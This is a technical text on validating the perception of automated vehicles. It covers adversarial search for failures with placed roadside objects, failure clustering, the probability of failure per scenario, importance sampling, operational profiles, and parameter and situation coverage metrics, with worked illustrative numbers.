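Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Adversaries*, searched for failures using bins, benches, trees and other everyday roadside objects. They turned guidelines from two Singapore authorities and three waste companies into 12 rules that a program can check. For example, a tree must be at least 3 m from a lamp post, and a bin must leave 1.5 m of the footpath free. When they placed objects at random, 56% of the scenes with one object satisfied all the rules, but only 1.6% of those with seven did. In each round, their tool, TrashFuzz, alters the objects one at a time, rejects any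 change that breaks a rule, and continues from the remaining change that had the greatest effect on the score.

Sun and colleagues ran it on Apollo 7.0 in LGSVL and found violations of 15 of 24 traffic rules. In most cases the car hesitated or did not proceed. For example, Apollo sometimes classified a bin as a pedestrian and waited for it to cross. In one much more dangerous case, an arrangement of bins led Apollo to treat a red light as green.

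For each of the 15 rules, the search found at least one scenario in which Apollo broke it. The resulting 62.5% is not the share of rules that Apollo breaks on a normal drive, and the count does not measure how often Apollo breaks any rule. Sun and colleagues list some parts of the same article separately, such as the rules for green, yellow and red lights. Counting by article gives 8 out of 13. Apollo might also break the other nine rules in scenarios that the search did not reach, and the 24 include only rules that the simulator and its maps could test.

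Sun and colleagues split the 24 rules into 82 specific ways of breaking them. Apollo broke the rules in an average of 7 of these ways with no added objects and 19.75 when TrashFuzz placed seven, so the objects did not cause every violation. The evolutionary algorithm of an earlier tool, LawBreaker, averaged 18.25 with seven objects under the same placement rules and with the same budget of 620 runs. Over four repetitions, the results ranged from 17 to 22 for TrashFuzz and from 15 to 23 for LawBreaker, so the difference may be due to chance. However, LawBreaker's average was also lower for every smaller number of objects, which makes a small advantage for TrashFuzz plausible.

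Plausible placements can also be rare. Seven objects can each stand in a permitted position and still form an arrangement that hardly ever occurs. The traffic rules in this experiment were Chinese, while the placement rules came mainly from Singapore. A developer should use the guidelines of the place where the car will drive.

Sun and colleagues describe their method as an attack because someone could deliberately arrange objects to cause errors in a car's perception. For a safety test, the arrangement only has to be one that could occur by accident, such as when residents put out their bins.

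### Failures that should not count

A long list of failures may reveal only one weakness. After a search finds a failure, it generates similar scenarios, and most of them fail for the same reason. Suppose a 300-run search of the van scene produces 60 failures. The developer would have three problems to investigate if 52 of the failures involved children in low-contrast clothing on unlit nights, six involved heavy occlusion in fog, and two involved a crouching person in rain at dusk.

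Clustering groups similar failures automatically. The tester converts every parameter to a scale from 0 to 1 and puts two failures in the same group if they are close on every parameter. The tester uses judgement to set the limit for how close they must be. A strict limit splits one weakness into several groups, while a loose one merges different weaknesses, so the report should give the limit along with the number of groups.

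Failures with similar parameters can have different causes. The tester can check for a common cause by changing one detail of a typical failure and rerunning it. When Pham and colleagues replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, the collision no longer occurred. This suggests that the deer's size or shape caused the failure, rather than its position.

Preventing duplicates during the search is even better. A diversity measure rewards scenarios that differ from the failures already found, for instance by adding points for distance from them in the parameter space. TrashFuzz uses a simpler method. Once Apollo breaks a rule in one of the 82 ways, the program removes that way from its list, so the search gains nothing from finding it again.

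A search can also get stuck in one region before it has found much. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, the search guided by neuron activation placed most objects to the left of the car, while the other score spread them more evenly. The share of activated neurons in the lidar network rose only from 81% to 83% over 300 scenes, so the neuron score offered little guidance. A poorly chosen score can have the same effect in traffic scenarios. Li and colleagues note that adding vehicles around the car may reduce the danger, because everyone slows down. Plotting the tested scenarios shows whether the search has explored the whole range. If it has not, the tester can restart it from several distant points or reserve part of the budget for random scenarios.

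Some failures come from the simulator. A search is especially likely to find these because a glitch that makes the pedestrian vanish scores highly as a failure. Pham and colleagues recorded the sensor data when the simulator produced them, when they passed to Apollo and when Apollo's perception software received them, and checked that the three records matched. They also slowed the simulation to a fifth of normal speed while taking measurements from the neural network's neurons, because at full speed the extra computation would have made Apollo drop images and miss objects for reasons unrelated to the scene.

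The same concern applies to Sun and colleagues' finding about misread traffic lights, which they attribute to an overloaded perception system. A slow test computer could produce the same symptom. To reduce this risk, they ran Apollo and the simulator on separate machines, kept average delays below 0.1 seconds and repeated each case at least three times, but they accept that they cannot fully rule out such effects. Rerunning the scene on faster hardware or in a second simulator would be a useful further check.

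Reruns are necessary even if the simulator works correctly. If the detection distance varies by a few metres between identical runs, the worst score out of 300 will partly reflect bad luck. The tester should repeat the worst scenarios with new random settings and expect the average score to improve.

Other failures are unavoidable for any driver. If the score rewards closeness to a collision and the search controls the pedestrian, the search will tend to steer the pedestrian into the car, a problem Tuncali and colleagues warn about. Li and colleagues list several test methods in which other road users caused many of the accidents, including 10 of the 31 produced by the tool DriveFuzz. In a method that placed vehicles at random and let them drive at constant speed, other vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents.

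The braking formula raises a similar doubt about some of Sim-ATAV's collisions. The car's speed ranged from 36 to 108 km/h, and Tuncali and colleagues placed it so that it was 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian was directly in front. At 108 km/h, the car would be 42 m away but would need 90 m to stop, given the delay and braking assumed for the van scene. It could avoid a collision only by steering or by braking earlier, while the pedestrian was still at the side of the road. The failures of the detection rule are better evidence about perception because they do not depend on the brakes.

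The tester can prevent such failures by limiting how other road users move. For the van scene, comparing the available distance with the stopping distance is enough to tell whether a safe response exists. Li and colleagues point out that in complicated traffic, finding this out can be as hard as building an autopilot.

Finally, the tester should run as many random scenarios as the search used, with the same ranges and pass criterion, to check whether the search missed any weaknesses. Suppose the search of the van scene found 60 failures in three groups, while 300 random runs produce only nine failures, but in five groups. The random runs then give a better overview because they reveal more weaknesses, though the search is still better for mapping one weakness in detail.

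### The child on the unlit night

In the van scene, the largest group of failures involves a child in low-contrast clothing on an unlit street at night. The tester can't use the search's own runs to estimate how often the software fails in this condition, because the program concentrated on the worst cases. Instead, the tester runs 200 new tests with the child, clothing and light fixed and the other details drawn at random, keeping only scenes in which the child appears far enough away for the car to stop. The software misses the child in 120 of these tests, meaning that it has no stable detection by the time the car must start to react. These numbers, like the others in this example, are illustrative.

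The result shows that the weakness exists, at least in this simulator, and does not come from a single unlucky run. The miss rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for scenes drawn in this way. The result also shows where the weakness lies, especially if the tester repeats the 200 tests with one condition changed. If the software misses an adult in the same clothes and darkness about as often, the child's size is not part of the problem. If it rarely misses a child under street lights, the developer can look for more training images of unlit streets, add a sensor that works in the dark, or exclude unlit streets from the ODD until a new version passes.

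The 120 misses do not show how often the weakness will matter on the road. The tester chose to make all 200 pedestrians children in low-contrast clothing on an unlit street. The software would miss 120 of them whether a real car met such a child every week or once in ten years.

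## How often failures would occur: nominal tests compared with stress tests

The 60% miss rate for children in low-contrast clothing on unlit streets at night matters more if such encounters are common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of encounters with a pedestrian behind a van happen on an unlit street at night, that 20% of the pedestrians wear low-contrast clothing and that 5% are children. If these three conditions are independent, they coincide in 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of all encounters, or 1 in 2,000. If the software fails in 60% of those and in none of the others, it fails in 0.6 × 0.0005 = 0.0003 of all encounters.

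A car with 20 such encounters a day would then detect a pedestrian too late about once every five and a half months. A fleet of 1,000 cars would do so six times a day.

### The probability of failure per scenario

The figure of 0.0003 is the probability of failure per scenario, or pfs. Zhao and colleagues define it as

pfs = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx.

Here x is a concrete scenario, and the integral covers every concrete scenario in the ODD. I(x) is 1 if the system fails in x and 0 if it passes. Op(x) is the operational profile, so each failure counts in proportion to how often its scenario occurs. If the system sometimes passes and sometimes fails in the same scenario, the tester can replace I(x) with the share of repetitions in which it fails.

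An ODD contains many logical scenarios, and the overall pfs is the average of their pfs values, weighted by each scenario's share of driving. If van scenes make up 2% of all scenarios, a pfs of 0.0003 within them adds 0.000006 to the overall pfs. To keep the numbers simple, the example below treats van scenes as the whole profile and leaves out encounters in which the car could not stop in time.

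Converting a pfs for late detections into a crash rate requires a model of what happens after the error. In one such model, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), lowering the probability of a perception failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 visibly reduces the probability of an accident. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also includes severity, multiplying the probability of a crash in each scenario by the crash's consequences and by how often the scenario occurs, then summing the results over the ODD.

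### What a nominal run without failures shows

To estimate the pfs with a nominal suite, the tester draws scenarios from the operational profile, runs them and divides the number of failures by the number of tests. In the van example, about 1 test in 20 takes place on an unlit street at night, and about 1 in 2,000 combines all three conditions.

Suppose the tester runs 3,000 such tests. The probability that none fails is (1 − 0.0003)³⁰⁰⁰, or 41%. There is a 22% chance that a suite of this size includes no child in dark clothing on an unlit street. The tester would need about 10,000 tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

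A run without failures still puts an upper bound on the pfs. If the pfs were 0.001, the tester would see 3,000 passes in a row only 5% of the time, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. After 3,000 passes, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the pfs is below about 0.001. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound after n tests without a failure is 3/n. Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to miles.

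The same network can therefore fail 60% of stress tests and no nominal tests. The stress result applies to only one encounter in 2,000, whereas the nominal result covers all encounters. However, the nominal result only rules out a pfs above 0.001, and the true value of 0.0003 is well below that.

ISO 21448 contains the same calculation for road tests. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain its example of an emergency braking system that might brake without reason. The required distance without such an event is

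distance = −ln(α) / A,

where A is the highest acceptable rate and α is the accepted chance that a system worse than this passes by luck. With α = 0.05, the numerator is 3.0.

Betschinske and colleagues say that a tester may not simply extend the test after a failure. A tester who plans from the start to accept one failure needs about 4,740 tests to support the same bound of 0.001, and accepting two takes about 6,300. Suppose instead that the tester plans 3,000 tests but, after seeing one failure, continues to 4,740 and passes the system if no more occur. A system with a pfs of exactly 0.001 would pass the original test 5% of the time, but it would pass 7.6% of the time if the tester allowed this extension.

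Prior knowledge, for example about an earlier version of the system, can reduce the number of tests needed. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge with the test results, but the answer depends on how the assessor expresses the prior knowledge. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only claims that the evidence supports and calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. However, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that naive attempts to be conservative can make the result too optimistic.

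Missing detail in the records can have the same effect. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only that four failures occurred, the assessor cannot tell how many were missed dangers. They find that claims based on such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously. A tester should therefore record the verdict for each run and the kind of any failure that occurred.

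### Which kind of testing removes more risk

Developers also test to find faults they can repair. Zhao and colleagues compare how safe the system is after those repairs, using a model that Frankl and colleagues published for ordinary software in 1998. In its simplest version, the system has a single failure region, which accounts for a share q of driving. If any test falls in the region, the developer repairs the fault and the pfs drops to zero. If no test does, the pfs stays at q. After t tests drawn at random from the operational profile, the expected pfs is

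q · (1 − q)ᵗ.

For scenario testing, the tester divides the ODD into n types of scenario and runs a fixed number of tests of each. If a test of the type that contains the fault has a chance d of revealing it, and the tester runs t/n tests of that type, the expected pfs is

q · (1 − d)^(t/n).

In this example, a tester runs 1,000 tests, 100 on each of ten scenario types, choosing scenarios within each type in proportion to how often they occur in real driving. A failure region with q = 0.001 lies entirely within one type. If that type makes up 1% of driving, a tenth of its scenarios fail, so d = 0.1. If it makes up 50%, one in 500 fails, so d = 0.002.

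| Share of driving that belongs to the faulty type | Chance that scenario testing misses the fault | Chance that random testing misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00003 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Scenario testing does better when the faulty type is rare on the road, because the tester runs it more often than it would occur in traffic. It does worse when the type makes up half of all driving, because only a tenth of the tests cover that type and the rest cover types that have no fault. The two methods perform equally well when the type's share of driving equals its share of the tests.

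Some faults, such as a failure to detect people in dark clothes, occur in every type of scenario, so the division into types makes no difference. Scenario testing then outperforms random driving only if its tests reveal the fault more often, that is, if d is greater than q. A search that concentrates on aggressive lane changes could easily be worse than random tests at finding such a fault.

The weakness in the van scene is a good case for scenario testing. Without the shortest distance band, which leaves only distances above 23 m, the grid has 972 cells, and 27 of them combine a child, low contrast and an unlit night. If each of these 27 has a 60% chance of failing, running every cell once will almost certainly reveal the weakness. The same number of tests drawn at random, according to how often each scenario occurs on the road, would miss it 75% of the time. But about 1.7% of the grid tests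 would fail, more than 50 times the pfs, because every cell is tested once, however rare it is on the road.

The number of repairs is a poor measure of the safety gained, as the IBM figures on rare faults suggest. Repairing 20 faults that each cause a failure once in 10 million scenarios lowers the pfs by 0.000002, while repairing one fault that causes a failure once in 2,000 scenarios lowers it by 0.0005. The more often a fault causes failures on the road, the more likely random testing is to find it.

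The model assumes that a repair removes the whole failure region and creates no new one. This is optimistic for a neural network, because retraining can change its behaviour on any input. If the faulty type makes up 1% of driving and retraining leaves 30% of the failure region, the expected pfs after scenario testing would be 0.0003 instead of almost zero, compared with 0.00056 after random testing. Scenario testing would still give a lower pfs, but the quality of the repair would matter about as much as the choice of tests.

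### Weighting stress tests by how often they occur

Importance sampling is a way of using stress scenarios to estimate the pfs. The tester runs hard scenarios more often than they occur on the road and then corrects for this by giving each result a weight:

weight = frequency in the operational profile / frequency in the tests.

Suppose the tester runs 1,000 tests of the van scene and gives each a 25% chance of taking place in the weak condition. Tests in that condition have a weight of 0.0005/0.25 = 0.002. All the others have a weight of 0.9995/0.75 = 1.33. About 250 tests fall in the weak condition, and 150 of them fail. The estimate is the sum of the weights of all failures, divided by the number of tests:

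150 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0003.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the tester repeated the experiment, is about 0.000023. The tester would need about 590,000 nominal tests to get the same precision. At 5 minutes per test, the low end of what Goyal and colleagues needed, those would take 5.6 years on one computer, while the 1,000 weighted tests would take three and a half days.

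Running exactly 250 tests in the weak condition, instead of leaving the number to chance, further reduces the standard error to 0.000015. The tester can also reuse the earlier stress result, since multiplying its miss rate of 120 in 200 by a frequency of 1 in 2,000 gives the same 0.0003. This works because the tester drew the remaining details of those 200 scenes at random, whereas the search did not draw its runs that way.

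The small standard error is misleading, however, because it holds only if no failures occur outside the weak condition. If one of the 750 tests outside that condition fails, its weight of 1.33 adds 1.33/1,000 = 0.0013 to the estimate, which rises from 0.0003 to 0.0016. The standard error rises from 0.000023 to 0.0013. This single failure adds more than four times as much to the estimate as all 150 failures in the weak condition.

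It is more worrying if the tests miss that failure. If the system also fails in 1 in 2,000 of the other scenarios, the true pfs is 0.0008. But there is a 69% chance that none of the 750 tests in those scenarios will fail, and the tester will then report 0.0003 with a standard error of 0.000023. By themselves, 750 passes only show that the failure rate outside the weak condition is below 0.004.

No choice of weights solves this problem. Ordinary scenarios make up nearly all of the profile, so a failure in one of them always has a weight of about 1 or more. Reporting two figures is better. The weighted tests show that the known weakness contributes about 0.0003, and the 3,000 nominal tests put an upper bound of about 0.001 on the total. If both runs came out as described and the profile is right, the pfs probably lies between these figures.

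*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) aims to make the estimates more dependable when few failures are available. It proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a limited number of samples, whereas the usual standard error is reliable only for large samples. But the guarantee applies only to the profile the tester supplies.

### One system under both kinds of test

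The best-known demonstration of importance sampling for autonomous vehicles is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published by Feng, Sun and colleagues in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the cars around the vehicle under test to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move at selected moments. In 400 m test drives on a simulated two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in 0.32% of drives with these trained cars and in 0.000016% of drives in ordinary simulated traffic, which was based on recordings of human drivers. The first rate is about 20,000 times the second, although the driving system was the same.

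By weighting each crash in the dangerous traffic, Feng and colleagues recovered the crash rate of ordinary traffic, within the precision of the experiment. Reaching a set precision took about 91,000 tests on average in the dangerous traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic.

One variant of their training method collected its data using the same dangerous behaviour that was being trained. The cars caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like progress, but this variant underestimated the crash rate. The cars may have become good at causing some kinds of crash and rarely caused others, in which case the estimate would have left out failures that should have had large weights.

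Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran nominal and stress tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. One part had 14 fixed scenarios, with test cases weighted toward those where the vehicle would have to brake hard. Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios (the paper's introduction says eight). It failed 26 of 33 tests in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and none of the 50 in which a pedestrian used a crosswalk. Across all scenarios, it failed 224 of 723 test cases (31%).

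In the other part, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town where other road users made dangerous moves, and the results were weighted to correct for those moves. This gave 0.003 crashes per mile, or one in about 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed a fault that the fixed scenarios had missed. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck when another car edged into its path at a particular relative position. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

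The 31% figure shows where Autoware needs work, but only the crash rate can be compared with human drivers. Both figures are more about driving behaviour than perception. Liu and colleagues define the safety they measure as the safety of a system whose functions are working without errors.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing perception. It reports tests of a commercial self-driving truck's planner in a simulated scene where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. At every time step, the test program added an error to the other vehicle's perceived position. At a distance of 50 m, the error along the road had a standard deviation of 2 m.

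When they drew the errors at random, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple car-following model tested for comparison crashed in 40.1% of its runs. They then searched for harmful errors with two methods. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A method based on a diffusion model, a kind of generative neural network, produced them in 3.1%.

The 2,000 runs support an upper bound of 0.0015 on the collision probability. Neither stress result changes this bound, because both methods favour errors that lead to a collision. The diffusion model is designed to sample failures in proportion to their real likelihood, so it can show which kinds of failure are most common, but not how common failures are overall. Under the assumed error model, the errors it found were far more likely than those from adaptive stress testing, so a developer with limited time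 should probably look at them first.

Even the random runs are nominal only in a limited sense, because Warner and colleagues chose the error distribution rather than measuring it on a real perception system. They meant it as an upper limit on the errors the sensors are allowed to make, and argue that a truck whose sensors meet this requirement should be at least as safe as the one tested. The test shifts the other vehicle's position but never removes it from the object list, so it doesn't cover cases where the software fails to detect the vehicle at all.

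A very fast simulator makes it possible to count rare failures directly. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports about 800 million simulations of four simple intersection scenarios, run over three weeks at more than 400 per second. These produced about 5,000 failures, or one in 160,000 runs. A simulator that has to render camera and lidar data for a neural network cannot run nearly this fast.

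Most of this work changes what other road users do or adds errors to the object list. In principle, the method also works for scenes that are hard to perceive. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) suggested a score based on how often the perception system confuses one class of object with another. But the tester would have to know how often each combination of light, clothing and occlusion occurs.

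### Where the operational profile comes from

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* recommends basing a profile on a continuous stream of data recorded by vehicles that drive many kilometres, because the tester can then count how often each scenario occurs. A collection of interesting clips would not allow this, since nobody knows how many uneventful kilometres lie between them.

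Liu and colleagues used 11,701 cases from a public dataset of one vehicle cutting in front of another to measure how distances and relative speeds are distributed. Their simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the rate of 3.00 in Michigan crash records. This comparison is a useful check on traffic behaviour, but it does not show whether children in dark clothes appear as often in the simulation as on real roads. The tests also covered only daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather.

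Estimating how often a rare combination occurs takes a lot of data. If the weak condition occurs once in 2,000 encounters, 50,000 recorded encounters will contain about 25 examples, and the estimated frequency will have a standard error of about 20% of its value. Multiplying the separate frequencies of darkness, clothing and children takes far fewer recordings, but the result is correct only if the three are independent. *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the real distribution is hard to obtain once a scenario has many parameters, and proposes a method that doesn't need it. The method gives the vehicle a score based on the difficult scenarios it fails, but this score doesn't estimate how often the vehicle would fail on the road.

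The final result has to include the uncertainty in the frequency. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method for this from ISO 21448. It splits a failure rate into two factors: how often the triggering condition occurs, and how likely the system is to fail when it does. The tester sets an upper bound for each factor and adds together the chances that each bound is wrong.

Suppose 20,000 recorded encounters contain ten that match the weak condition. The estimated frequency is 0.0005, with an upper bound of 0.00092 at 97.5% confidence. The 120 misses in 200 tests give an upper bound of 67% on the miss rate at the same confidence. Multiplying the two bounds gives an upper bound of about 0.0006 on this weakness's contribution to the pfs, with 95% confidence. That is about twice the estimate of 0.0003, and nearly all of the difference comes from uncertainty in the frequency. More recordings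 would therefore tighten the bound, but another thousand simulations would hardly change it.

### When the profile is wrong

If the tester's figure for the frequency of the weak condition is wrong by some factor, the reported pfs is wrong by the same factor. In each row below, the tester uses the original profile and reports a pfs of 0.0003.

| What is really true | Real frequency of the weak condition | Real pfs |
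|---|---|---|
| The profile is correct | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| Only 1% of pedestrians on unlit streets at night are children | 0.0001 | 0.00006 |
| 40% of pedestrians on unlit streets at night wear low-contrast clothing | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| In winter, 15% of encounters happen on unlit streets at night | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |

In the second and third rows, the overall shares of children and low-contrast clothing can still be correct, but it is a mistake to assume that they stay the same at night. None of these errors affects the reported standard error, which covers only random variation between test runs.

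The bias can be just as large when the perception software labels the recordings. If the software misses 60% of the children in the weak condition and never detects them later in the drive, the measured frequency will be 0.0002 instead of 0.0005, and the estimated pfs will be 0.00012 instead of 0.0003. The weaker the software is in a condition, the rarer that condition will appear. Using labels from people or from a different sensor avoids this bias.

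Profiles also go out of date. In the winter example, shorter days change the profile even though the car and the city stay the same. A move to a district with fewer street lamps could have a similar effect. The vehicle can also change its own profile. Putze and colleagues, cited by Betschinske and colleagues, point out that a system that drives continuously influences the situations it gets into. For example, a planner that keeps further away from parked vans gives the perception software more time to detect anyone behind them.

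A software update may change the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad assume a stable profile and fixed operating conditions, for instance city streets on a dry day at 10 to 15 m/s with software version 5.2. Results from version 5.2 therefore do not automatically apply to version 5.3. They mention methods that carry over some of the earlier evidence if there is good reason to think the new version is better. They also mention staged deployment, in which a small amount of safe driving justifies a little more.

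An update can also make an importance sampling plan out of date. Ge and colleagues note that the set of challenging scenarios shifts as the vehicle changes. If retraining has fixed the weakness with children at night, the old plan will spend a quarter of its tests on a condition that no longer causes failures. Any new weakness will probably be among the ordinary scenarios, where the plan has few tests and each failure has a large weight.

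The tester can prepare for such changes by storing the conditions and verdict of every run. When the profile changes, the tester then only has to recalculate the weights, not run new simulations. For the winter profile, the weight of each test in the weak condition rises from 0.002 to 0.006, and the same 150 failures give a pfs of 0.0009. The report should also list the failure rate for each condition, so that a reader who knows the streets can put in other frequencies.

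### What each kind of suite reveals and hides

| Suite | Reveals | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked nominal scenarios | Whether an update has broken something basic | The pfs, and any weakness in conditions that nobody picked |
| Nominal scenarios sampled from the profile | The pfs or an upper bound on it, and common failures that nobody expected | Rare weaknesses, unless the suite is very large |
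| Stress scenarios for a known weakness | How often the system fails in that condition | How often the condition occurs, and weaknesses that nobody has listed |
| Adversarial search | Combinations of conditions that cause failures | How often the system fails, even within the conditions it finds |
| Stress scenarios with importance weights | How much a known weakness adds to the pfs | Rare failures outside the weak condition, and errors in the profile |

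## Computing coverage and reading the result

The pfs describes how often a system fails. Coverage describes what the tester has tried, and it is always a fraction:

coverage = listed items that appear in at least one test / all items on the list.

Coverage items can be single values such as fog, combinations of values, parts of a parameter range, traffic situations or neurons in the network. In the van scene, the same four tests can cover 100% of one list of items and 0.3% of another.

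### Counting values, pairs and triples

The simplest measure looks at one parameter at a time. The tester divides its range into bins (for occlusion 0–25%, 25–50% and 50–75%) and calculates

coverage of a parameter = bins with at least one test / all bins of that parameter.

The six parameters of the van scene have 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 bins, or 20 in total. Together, the four tests below use all 20. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

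| Test | Light | Weather | Occlusion | Contrast | Pedestrian | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day | Dry | 0–25% | High | Adult | 40–50 m |
| B | Dusk | Rain | 25–50% | Medium | Adult | 30–40 m |
| C | Lit night | Fog | 50–75% | Low | Crouching | 20–30 m |
| D | Unlit night | Dry | 50–75% | Medium | Child | 10–20 m |

Every parameter has a coverage of 100%, yet the suite contains no child in the rain and no standing adult at night.

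To count such combinations, testers use t-way coverage:

t-way coverage = combinations of values of any t parameters that appear in at least one test / all such combinations.

For t = 2, the list contains every pair of values from two different parameters. Light and weather alone give 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of values, and all 15 pairs of parameters together give 166. For t = 3, the 20 groups of three parameters give 732 triples of values. For t = 6, the list is the full grid of 1,296 cells.

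Each test contains one pair of values for every pair of parameters, so it covers 15 pairs and, by the same reasoning, 20 triples. No pair of values appears twice in the four tests above, so together they cover 60 pairs and 80 triples.

| What the tester counts | Items on the list | Covered by the four tests | Coverage | Tests needed for 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 20 | 20 | 100% | 4 |
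| Pairs | 166 | 60 | 36% | At least 16 |
| Triples | 732 | 80 | 11% | At least 48 |
| Cells | 1,296 | 4 | 0.3% | 1,296 |

Light and distance have four bins each, so they form 16 pairs. A test can contain only one of these, so covering all pairs of parameter values takes at least 16 tests. Adding any third parameter gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 triples, so covering all triples takes at least 48 tests.

Averaging over parameters can also hide a large gap. Suppose a tester runs no tests at night but uses every bin of the other five parameters. Coverage of light is then 50%, but the average over all six parameters is still 92%, even though at least half of the 1,296 cells have no test.

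### A weakness that pair coverage can miss

Pair coverage needs relatively few tests to look for faults that depend on only two conditions. It can miss the known weakness in the van scene, which depends on three: a child, low-contrast clothing and an unlit street at night.

Suppose a suite of 20 tests covers all 166 pairs. It must include someone in low-contrast clothing on an unlit street, a child on an unlit street and a child in low-contrast clothing, but these can be three separate tests. The software may pass all three, for example because the person in low-contrast clothing on the unlit street is an adult and the child in low-contrast clothing crosses by day. Light, contrast and posture have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Twenty tests cover at most 20 of these, so at least 16 remain untested, possibly including the one where the software fails.

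Full triple coverage would include the weak combination, but perhaps only once. Since the software misses 60% of the children in this condition, it would pass a single test 40% of the time. The chance that it passes five such tests in a row is 1%. A tester who suspects only these three parameters can require triple coverage for them and pair coverage for the rest. That takes at least 36 tests instead of 48, and the tester can use the difference to repeat tests.

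### The space between the tests

A bin counts as covered after one test, whatever its width. Suppose the software fails only when the van hides 68–75% of the pedestrian. These failures occupy 7 of the 25 percentage points in the 50–75% bin, so one test at a random point in the bin has a 28% chance of finding them. A tester who always uses the middle of the bin, 62.5%, will never find them.

Ten random tests in the bin raise the chance of including a failure to 96%. Four evenly spaced tests, at about 53, 59, 66 and 72% occlusion, will certainly include one because no gap between them is as wide as the region where the software fails, though the tester does not know that width in advance. Zhao and colleagues cite the arbitrary division of continuous parameters into bins as one reason to doubt coverage figures.

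Another approach measures the volume of the scenario space. It comes from Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*. They multiply the widths of all continuous ranges by the number of combinations of discrete values:

V = (width of range 1) × (width of range 2) × … × (number of discrete combinations).

A single test is a point and has no volume. The tester therefore assigns it a small box, which extends a distance wᵢ to either side of the tested value for each continuous parameter i. The volume of a box is

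V₀ = 2w₁ × 2w₂ × …

Coverage is the share of V that the boxes fill. Full coverage takes V/V₀ evenly spaced tests, rounded up.

In the van scene, occlusion ranges over 75 points and distance over 40 m. If the tester treats contrast as discrete, the other four parameters have 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations, so the volume is 75 × 40 × 108 = 324,000. The table shows how much of this volume 1,296 evenly spaced tests cover under three assumptions about box size.

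| One test stands for | V₀ | Tests needed for 100% | Coverage with 1,296 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±12.5 points of occlusion, ±5 m | 250 | 1,296 | 100% |
| ±6.25 points, ±2.5 m | 62.5 | 5,184 | 25% |
| ±1 point, ±0.5 m | 2 | 162,000 | 0.8% |

The rows use the same tests and differ only in how far a result is assumed to apply to its surroundings. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues take the box size from a "tolerable resolution" set by the verification requirement, but nobody has shown that a neural network behaves uniformly within a box of any particular size. The pilot sweep gives a hint about where the boxes should be small, which is where the detection rate changes quickly.

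They also propose a stricter ratio that counts a unit of volume only if a test in it ended safely. In the van scene at 50 km/h, the car cannot stop in time in any of the 324 cells with a distance of 10–20 m, so this ratio could not exceed 75% under a no-collision rule that relies on braking. They accept that some scenarios have no safe outcome and ask for separate confirmation of each such case.

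### Traffic situations and behaviour

A list can also consist of situations instead of parameter values. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) defines a situation by its features, such as a junction, oncoming traffic or a pedestrian crossing. Three features that can each be present or absent give 2³ = 8 classes. If the recordings contain only one of these classes, class coverage is 12.5%.

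Real features depend on one another. For example, a car can change lanes only on a road with several lanes. Schallau and colleagues therefore arrange the features in a tree and count the combinations that the tree permits. A program uses precise rules to classify recorded segments, such as counting a segment as driving through a junction if the car is in one for at least 80% of the recorded moments.

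They applied this to 100 simulated drives of five minutes each in CARLA. Treating each vehicle in turn as the car under test gave them 113,767 segments, or 1,104 hours of driving. A small tree with only the road layout and related manoeuvres reached 100% coverage after 12,233 segments. The full tree, which added other road users, weather and time of day, reached only 26% after all the segments, with 3,702 classes never appearing. The difference is due entirely to the choice of tree, since both used the same recordings.

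More driving of the same kind would close the gap slowly. In a tree that combined the road layout with other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained 75% of the segments. To find what was missing, Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found five, including a stop sign in heavy traffic. A tester can build that scene directly. But even a perfect suite might not reach 100% coverage, because the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of possible classes and may permit some that cannot occur.

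For recordings from real cars, the rules classify each segment using the perception software's own object list. If the software misses a pedestrian, the rules will put that segment in a class without pedestrians, and the failure will look like a gap in test coverage.

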